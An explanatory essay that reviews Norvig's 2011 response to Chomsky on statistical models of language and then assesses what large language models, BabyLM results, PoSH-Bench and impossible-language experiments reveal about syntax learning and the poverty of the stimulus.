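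The two results refute the idea that a simple statistical model can't tell these sentences apart, but they don't show that probability measures grammaticality. Norvig considers it an advantage that his kind of model gives both sentences a far lower probability than "Effective green products sell well", which a yes-or-no grammar can't do. But a low probability could then come from either bad grammar or a strange thought.

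*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) treats the probability of a sentence as depending on how likely people are to express its message and on whether they express it grammatically. "Cordelia went to the store herself" is grammatical and "He went to the store herself" is not, but a good model may still assign the second a higher probability, because people talk about someone they call "he" far more often than about someone named Cordelia. Comparing probabilities is informative when the two sentences have nearly the same message and differ by one error. Chomsky's pair doesn't meet that condition, since it isn't clear what message the reversed sentence would have.

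### Whether grammar comes in degrees

Norvig also argues that grammaticality is a matter of probability. Speakers disagree about some sentences, and the same speaker may give different answers on different days. Dictionaries list "quake" as a verb that takes no object, but someone wrote "It quaked her bowels". A yes-or-no grammar must either reject this as a mistake or allow it along with many worse sentences. In a probabilistic grammar, "quake" can take an object with low probability. Norvig borrows another example from the linguist Steven Abney, about a 15th-century Englishman who orders ale every day. If each person's vowels changed all at once, and his changed a day before the publican's, the publican would hear "eel" when he ordered ale. Gradual change is easier to describe with probabilities.

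In *On Norvig on Chomsky on Stats*, the generative linguist Norbert Hornstein (2012) objects that Norvig confuses grammaticality with acceptability, which is how good a sentence sounds. The objection rests on Chomsky's distinction between competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, what the speaker actually says. How good a sentence sounds depends on its grammar, but also on its length, how common its words are and how odd the thought is. Hornstein's example of a grammatical sentence that sounds terrible is "That that that Bill kissed Mary is fine is certain is deplorable". "More people visited Rome last year than I did" sounds fine but is ungrammatical. Speakers' judgments could therefore be hesitant and varied even if the grammar itself is yes-or-no, because memory and word frequency also affect them.

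Hornstein also points to judgments that don't vary. Every English speaker knows that John does the pleasing in "John is eager to please" but not in "John is easy to please". In *degrees of grammaticality* (2015), he adds that everyone ranks "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" above a scrambled version.

Hornstein is right that varied judgments don't prove that grammar is probabilistic. But linguists who attribute the variation to performance need to say in advance how memory and frequency affect judgments, or they can explain away any counterexample. Norvig caricatures competence as what Chomsky "imagines that they should do", when Chomsky means knowledge that speakers really have. Norvig also accuses him of declaring the facts of language use out of bounds, though he has just quoted a passage in which Chomsky says that observed use "may provide evidence".

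The dispute continued with better models. Lau, Clark and Lappin argued that people's knowledge of grammar is probabilistic. In *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously* (2018), Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues tested two of Lau et al.'s models and concluded that the models involve a tradeoff, because they miss phenomena that existing theories of syntax capture.

### What a child could learn from examples

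The fifth claim in Norvig's list rests on a theorem that E. M. Gold proved in 1967. Gold imagined a learner who hears sentences from an unknown language and must eventually work out exactly which language it is. Suppose the only word is "ha". In one possible language, sentences can have any length, and each of the others has a maximum length. The learner has heard "ha", "ha ha" and "ha ha ha". If she guesses that there is no maximum, and the maximum is really three, nothing she hears will show that she is wrong, because her guess allows every sentence that the real language does. If she always guesses that the maximum is the length of the longest sentence so far, she will never get the right answer when there is no maximum. Gold showed that no strategy can guarantee success for context-free grammars, which cover all these languages and many more.

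Norvig writes that Chomsky and others took this to mean that children need an innate "language organ". He answers with a 1969 result by J. J. Horning, who showed that a learner can identify a probabilistic context-free grammar to within any margin of error. With probabilities, the absence of a sentence becomes evidence. If speakers of the language with no maximum stop after each "ha" with probability 1/2, then 7/8 of their sentences have three words or fewer. The chance that 100 sentences in a row are all that short is (7/8)^100, or about 1 in 630,000. A child who has heard 100 such sentences in a row can therefore be fairly confident that there is a maximum.

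Norvig is right that Gold's theorem doesn't prove that language is innate. Children don't have to identify a language perfectly, and nobody chooses sentences to trick them. But Horning's learner starts out knowing that the language has a probabilistic context-free grammar, which is a lot to know at birth, and Horning's result doesn't show that a child could find the right grammar in a few years.

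Chomsky had also objected that a child can't learn a billion parameters in a childhood of 100 million seconds (about three years), because that would require learning ten every second. Norvig replies that nobody proposes learning them one at a time, since smoothing sets huge numbers at once. He thinks adults know billions of facts about language, such as that people call an important football match "the big game" and not "the large game". His reply answers Chomsky's arithmetic, though the figure of "billions" is his guess.

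Chomsky gave Katz a simpler argument for innateness. An ape can do roughly the same statistical analysis as a human infant, but only the infant picks language out of the noise. This shows that infants have something apes lack, but that difference could be a stronger general ability to learn. Norvig agrees that humans have some innate capacity for language and says nobody knows whether it is specific to language.

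### Prediction and explanation

Norvig thinks the main disagreement is about accurate description and insight. One of his examples is the spelling rule "I before E except after C", which he checked against a trillion words of English. Out of every 10,000 words, 177 contain "ie" and 46 contain "ei". The plain rule "I before E" is therefore right in 177 cases out of 223, for an accuracy that Norvig gives as 0.793. After a C, the counts are 14 for "cie" and 5 for "cei". Adding "except after C" loses the 14 and gains the 5, so the full rule is right in only 168 cases, an accuracy of 0.753. (Norvig's table gives the frequency of "ie" after other letters as 0.163. It should read 0.0163, the number he uses in the calculation.)

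The exception makes the rule less accurate, which few people would have guessed without counting. But the counts don't explain English spelling, and Norvig says that insight would require a model that includes sounds, syllables and the languages that words came from. Hornstein's remark that "Theory tells you what to count" applies here, because some teachers limit the rule to cases where the letters sound like "ee", which would exclude three of Norvig's four counterexamples, "science", "society" and "ancient".

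Norvig's handshake example supports Chomsky more than Norvig seems to notice. If n Supreme Court justices all shake hands with each other, there are n × (n − 1) / 2 handshakes. A table listing the answers for zero to nine justices agrees with the formula every time, and Norvig says the two express the same theory. But if Congress adds a tenth justice, the formula gives the answer, 45, while the table has no entry for ten. The formula works for ten because it captures why there are that many handshakes, which is the kind of understanding Chomsky wants from linguistics.

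Norvig explains the disagreement more generally with a 2001 paper by the statistician Leo Breiman, which describes two cultures of statisticians. The first, which Breiman thought included 98% of statisticians, assumes that a fairly simple process produced the data and estimates its parameters. The second uses whatever complicated function best predicts new data, and doesn't expect it to resemble the real process. Breiman warned the first group that their conclusions are about their model, and may be wrong about nature if the model fits badly. Norvig plausibly concludes that Chomsky objects to the second culture, not to probability. The ideal gas law, which summarizes the motions of countless molecules, is both probabilistic and insightful. Chomsky told Katz that there is "nothing wrong with statistics" and that the question is what people use it for.

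Breiman's test of predicting new data is stricter than Chomsky's phrase "approximating unanalyzed data" suggests, since a model can't pass it by memorizing the data it was trained on. But a model can predict well for the wrong reasons. One built from Chomsky's film of the view from his window might predict falling leaves for years and still be useless for predicting how things fall on the Moon.

Chomsky's argument about the history of science was weaker. Liberman, in *Straw men and Bee Science*, points out that Karl von Frisch, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on bees, relied heavily on watching them in the field. He began this work after a colleague's laboratory experiments had "proved" that bees are colour-blind. His student Martin Lindauer recorded how one bee spent its time over 25 days. Liberman grants that they collected these observations to explain something, and that explanation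 is the key motive of science. Chomsky conceded to Katz that approximating data was "not totally" new.

Norvig's own evidence on this point is poor. He looked through the titles and abstracts in one issue each of *Science* and *Cell*, along with the 2010 Nobel Prizes in science, and judged that "100%" were more about accurate modelling than insight. The list in the 2019 copy of his essay has 15 titles from *Science* and 8 from *Cell*. One is about the mutation behind dark peppered moths, another is about how diet drives changes in gut microbes, and a third is about a "packing mechanism" for DNA. These sound like explanations. Norvig admits that he may be biased and that the judgment is hard to make, but a count by one interested party is still a weak test. It also doesn't address Chomsky's complaint, which was about unanalyzed data, not careful experiments.

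Norvig's financial comparison is worse. He writes that the intellectual offspring of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, bring in several trillion dollars a year, while Chomsky's bring in well under a billion. He concedes that this may seem crass. The larger problem is that the first figure includes the whole telecommunications industry, which would make money whether or not anyone understood grammar. Revenue is some evidence that a technology works, but Chomsky had never denied that statistical methods could be useful.

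Norvig put his position more simply in an online discussion in May 2011. He agreed that science aims both to represent the world accurately and to find simple explanations, and said that statistical models of language were better for both. A linguist asked him for concrete examples, since such models had taught the field little about relative clauses or the passive.

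## Have large language models settled the argument?

Large language models have settled part of the argument. They show that a learner with no built-in grammar can acquire most English syntax from enough text. But models trained on only as much language as a child hears still fail on some of the constructions that matter most to Chomsky's case. A model can also learn a language differently from the way people do.

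### Learning syntax from text

Researchers usually test a model's grammar with minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. "The boy said the girl likes herself" is grammatical, but "The boy said the girl likes himself" is not, because "himself" can't refer back as far as the boy. The test compares the probabilities a language model gives the two sentences. Because the sentences differ only in the last word, only that word's probability matters. If the model gives "herself" a probability of 0.03 and "himself" 0.01 (invented numbers), the grammatical sentence is three times as probable and the model gets the pair right. Guessing would get half the pairs right. The two sentences also have nearly the same message, which Hu and colleagues considered necessary for a fair comparison.

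A model could get this pair right by learning only that "herself" often follows "girl". That shortcut fails on "The boy said the girl's dad likes himself", where "herself" would be wrong. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026), Yang, Bisazza and colleagues included both kinds of pair in PoSH-Bench, a test with 500 pairs for each of nine sentence types. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored over 90% on all nine.

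GPT-5.4 was probably trained on linguistics textbooks that discuss these constructions, so its score is hard to interpret. GPT-2, from 2019, is easier to interpret because it learned only by predicting the next word in 40 gigabytes of text, perhaps 7 billion words. It scored 95% on one group of constructions and nearly 80% on two others, but did badly on the fourth.

In a minimal-pair test, a model chooses the better of two sentences, which is easier than judging one sentence by itself, as people can. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, report this objection but accept minimal pairs as a sign of syntactic ability. That seems reasonable, since a model with no syntactic ability would have trouble scoring 95% on pairs designed to rule out shortcuts.

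A network with no built-in grammar still has built-in assumptions, and the way it learns can push it towards grammatical structure. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) describe two experiments that trained networks on the same data. Networks trained only to turn statements into questions learned a rule about word order, while those with a more realistic training objective learned the correct rule, which depends on the structure of the sentence.

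### Learning from what a child hears

Chomsky's case for universal grammar relies on the poverty of the stimulus, the argument that children hear too little evidence to rule out wrong grammars and must therefore be born with constraints. Yes-or-no questions are the classic example. To turn "The man who did read the book will leave" into a question, an English speaker moves "will" to the front. A child might instead guess that the first auxiliary verb moves, which would give "Did the man who read the book will leave?" Most questions have only one auxiliary, so they fit both rules. Yang and colleagues found that only about 0.2% of the sentences in their child-like corpus could distinguish between the two rules, yet children reliably use the right one by about age five.

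GPT-2's success doesn't answer this argument, because GPT-2 had far more evidence than a child does. Estimates of how much a child hears by age five range from 6 million to 60 million words. DeepSeek trained its model on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words. A child who heard 10 million words a year would need about a million years to hear that many.

In the BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, researchers train models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder track. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues chose the larger limit because children can learn a language from fewer words (*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, 2025). The standard corpus mixes speech to children with children's stories, film subtitles, other conversation and simple encyclopedia articles.

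The best results come close to human scores on BLiMP, a broad test of grammar with 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs. According to Bazin and colleagues, the strongest model they compared, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%, and their pooled judgments reach 96%. GPT-BERT won the BabyLM Challenge in 2024, and no new entry in the 100-million-word track beat its overall language performance the next year, according to *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 challenge added a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese. In May, the best English BLiMP score in that track was 80.75%, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026).

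But BLiMP mostly tests common constructions. PoSH-Bench concentrates on the rare ones that linguists cite as evidence for innate grammar, and small models do much worse on it. The table gives the percentage of pairs that networks with GPT-2's design got right, by amount of training text. The last column is for the original GPT-2.

| Construction | Grammatical / ungrammatical | 10M words | 50M words | 100M words | 40 GB |
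|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Will the man who did read the book leave? / Did the man who read the book will leave? | 55 | 54 | 52 | 79 |
| Islands (phrases that a question word can't move out of) | Who did he trust after seeing Jack? / Who did he trust Jack after seeing? | 68 | 76 | 82 | 95 |
| Reflexives | The boy said the girl likes herself / himself | 53 | 62 | 73 | 78 |
| "Wanna" | When do you wanna laugh? / Who do you wanna laugh? | 65 | 75 | 92 | 44 |

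GPT-2 probably failed on "wanna" because the word is rare in written text. The scores for questions are more damaging, because ten times as much child-like text didn't help, and at 100 million words the network was no better than chance.

Yang and colleagues also trained networks on text from which they had removed the sentences that directly teach these constructions. The networks still scored above chance on all four, and the removal had no consistent effect. The researchers conclude that networks can learn structure from indirect evidence, which is convincing for islands but less so for questions. An n-gram model that uses only the previous four words can't represent the rule for questions, yet it scored 57.5% on them after training on 100 million words, better than the network's 52%. A score slightly above chance may therefore come from accidental word patterns in the test.

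Building in some of the missing assumptions hasn't fixed this. Yang and colleagues tried training a network on nested brackets before English, using each sentence's grammatical structure to guide its attention, and making it focus on nearby words early in training. These changes improved the network's grammar in general but didn't consistently improve its results on PoSH-Bench.

The comparison with children is inexact, since each side has an advantage. BabyLM models may go through their text ten times, while a child hears each sentence once, but a child has people to talk to and reasons to talk. Bazin and colleagues rightly conclude that BabyLM results neither refute the poverty of the stimulus nor show that universal grammar is necessary. The failures are evidence against particular networks, and a better one could still succeed without any innate grammar.

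### Possible and impossible languages

In March 2023 Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote in a *New York Times* essay, "The False Promise of ChatGPT", that large language models are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". An impossible language here is one that people can't learn. If a model learned such languages as well as it learned possible ones, Chomsky's earlier objection about explanation would apply to it.

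Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested this claim by altering the 100-million-word BabyLM corpus. Some of their artificial languages shuffle the words of each sentence, and others reverse some or all of them. The subtlest have a rule that depends on counting words, which no known human language has. In the control language, a marker for singular or plural comes right after the verb, as in "He clean S his very messy bookshelf". In the impossible version, the marker comes four words later, as in "He clean his very messy bookshelf S".

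The researchers trained GPT-2 small, a network with about 124 million parameters, five times on each language. They measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so a lower number means better learning. English had lower perplexity than any shuffled version throughout training. The reversed languages were much closer to their control, and the counting languages differed only slightly from theirs. In a more specific test, GPT-2 predicted the marker better when it came right after the verb, but it also learned to expect the marker four words later.

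So GPT-2 did learn real language more easily, contrary to the essay, but it could also learn languages that Chomsky considers impossible. Later experiments cast doubt even on the advantage for real language. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, applied six such changes to nine languages, using 90 million tokens of Wikipedia for each. GPT-2 learned the real language more easily in 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would give, and it learned backwards English more easily than normal English.

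Two of the six changes may explain much of the difference. One swaps only the first and third tokens of a sentence. The other reverses the whole sentence, which leaves every word as far from its neighbours as before. GPT-2 did better on the real language in only 4 of the 18 comparisons with these changes, but in 24 of the other 36. This fits a suggestion by Kallini and colleagues that GPT-2 learns a language more easily when words that help predict each other are close together. Such a bias would make shuffled text hard to learn, but not reversed text. Human language shares this bias, but the bias is much weaker than the constraints Chomsky has in mind.

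Ziv and colleagues warn that their results might not hold for larger models. They also note that they split words into tokens differently and changed some training settings, and their reported computing time suggests that they trained only once per language. Other results are mixed. In *Anything Goes?* (2025), Yang, Aoyama and colleagues extended the test to more languages and reached conclusions closer to Kallini's. *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* (2026) describes another experiment in which models eventually did about equally well on real and altered languages but learned the altered ones more slowly.

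The linguist Tim Hunter has objected that Kallini's experiment never compares a counting rule with one based on phrases. A rule that puts the marker right after the verb is also a counting rule, with a count of zero. The experiment may therefore show only that GPT-2 prefers short distances to long ones.

Researchers also disagree about what would count as success. In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025), Bowers and Mitchell argue that if a model easily learns even some impossible languages, it is ruled out as an account of human learning. Futrell and Mahowald, who worked on the Kallini study, reply that people may fail the same test. In a 2003 experiment by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, people learned an impossible version of Italian about as fast and as well as the real language. Defenders of generative grammar cite the same experiment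 for its brain scans, which showed different activity for real and impossible rules. If they are right, people differ from models in how they process impossible rules, which a learning curve can't measure. Linguists don't agree on which languages are impossible, either. In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025), Leivada, Montero and colleagues write that the field still lacks "a solid theory" of this.

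### Looking inside a model

Norvig argued in 2011 that people could learn from where a statistical model succeeds and fails. Researchers can now also change a network's internal numbers and observe the effect. Kallini and colleagues gave a trained network the start of a sentence with a singular subject, then the same words with a plural subject. They copied the internal numbers for one word from the plural run into the singular run. If the network then predicted a plural marker, those numbers must have carried the information that the subject was plural. That information was at the subject in the early layers and at the last word before the marker in later layers. Networks trained on the counting languages showed the same pattern as the control, so finding a tidy mechanism inside a model doesn't show that its language is a natural one.

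A more ambitious study looked for a grammatical category. In "What did Ruth like?", the word "what" (the filler) belongs in the empty place after "like" (the gap). Generative linguists say that the same relation occurs in relative clauses and in sentences such as "That book, Ruth liked". In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) asked whether a language model also treats these as one thing. They used Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on about 300 billion tokens. They searched for the combination of internal numbers that controls the model's behaviour in one construction, then tested whether swapping it had the same effect in another.

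They found a representation shared by seven types of construction. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) reports that common constructions such as questions contribute most to it, while rare ones such as "That book, Ruth liked" mainly draw on it. The effect is also stronger when both sentences are about living things or both are about objects.

This is good evidence that training on text can produce an abstraction that linguists had proposed for other reasons. It also suggests something new, that learners may work out rare constructions from common ones. That is the kind of insight Norvig hoped for. However, the researchers knew where to look because linguists had already grouped the constructions together, which supports Hornstein's remark about theory guiding what to count. Futrell and Mahowald also warn that a search method with too much freedom can find structure that isn't there. And Pythia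 was trained on thousands of times more language than a child hears, so the experiment can't show that children form the same abstraction.

### Whether people learn the same way

Steven Piantadosi, a psychologist, argued in 2023 that modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language. He has a strong case against the claim that statistical learning can't produce syntax at all. But the poverty of the stimulus argument is about children, and Bazin and colleagues point out that high scores on these tests still require more words than any child hears.

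Generative linguists have defended the opposite extreme. In *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025), Bolhuis and colleagues argue that models can't inform the study of human language. They say that models analyse strings of words using vast amounts of data, while the mind builds hierarchical structures from little input. Futrell and Mahowald reply that a system trained on strings can still learn hierarchy, just as people hear only sounds but learn more than patterns of sound. Their reasoning is sound, and the experiments on models' internal workings support it. Models still learn from far more data than people do, a difference Futrell and Mahowald regard as a subject for research.

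Futrell and Mahowald take a middle position in "How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models" (2025). They argue that models can suggest what a learner needs to acquire language but don't replace linguistic theories. In their view, the models' success counts against the idea that learners need rigid biases specific to language. Weak general preferences, such as one for keeping related words close together, might provide much of what a learner needs.

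The linguist Philip Resnik asks why anyone would expect aliens who learned English by reading everything ever written to process it as people do. He notes that sharks find prey by sensing electric fields, while dolphins use echoes. Futrell and Mahowald answer that dolphin scientists would still learn a lot from sharks, because they would have to reconsider what hunting requires. Both points are fair, since studying sharks can show that an animal can hunt without echolocation, but only experiments on dolphins can show how dolphins hunt.

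The third BabyLM challenge began to measure this difference by scoring models separately for performance and for resemblance to people. The second score included how well a model predicts reading times and whether it learns words in the same order as children. In the 10-million-word track, Charpentier and colleagues gave the performance prize to a model that scored 58.3 on language tasks but only 8.4 for human-likeness. The winner for human-likeness scored 53.2 on the tasks and 31.5 for human-likeness. The two scores tended to rise together in the other tracks, so better learners are sometimes, but not always, more human-like.
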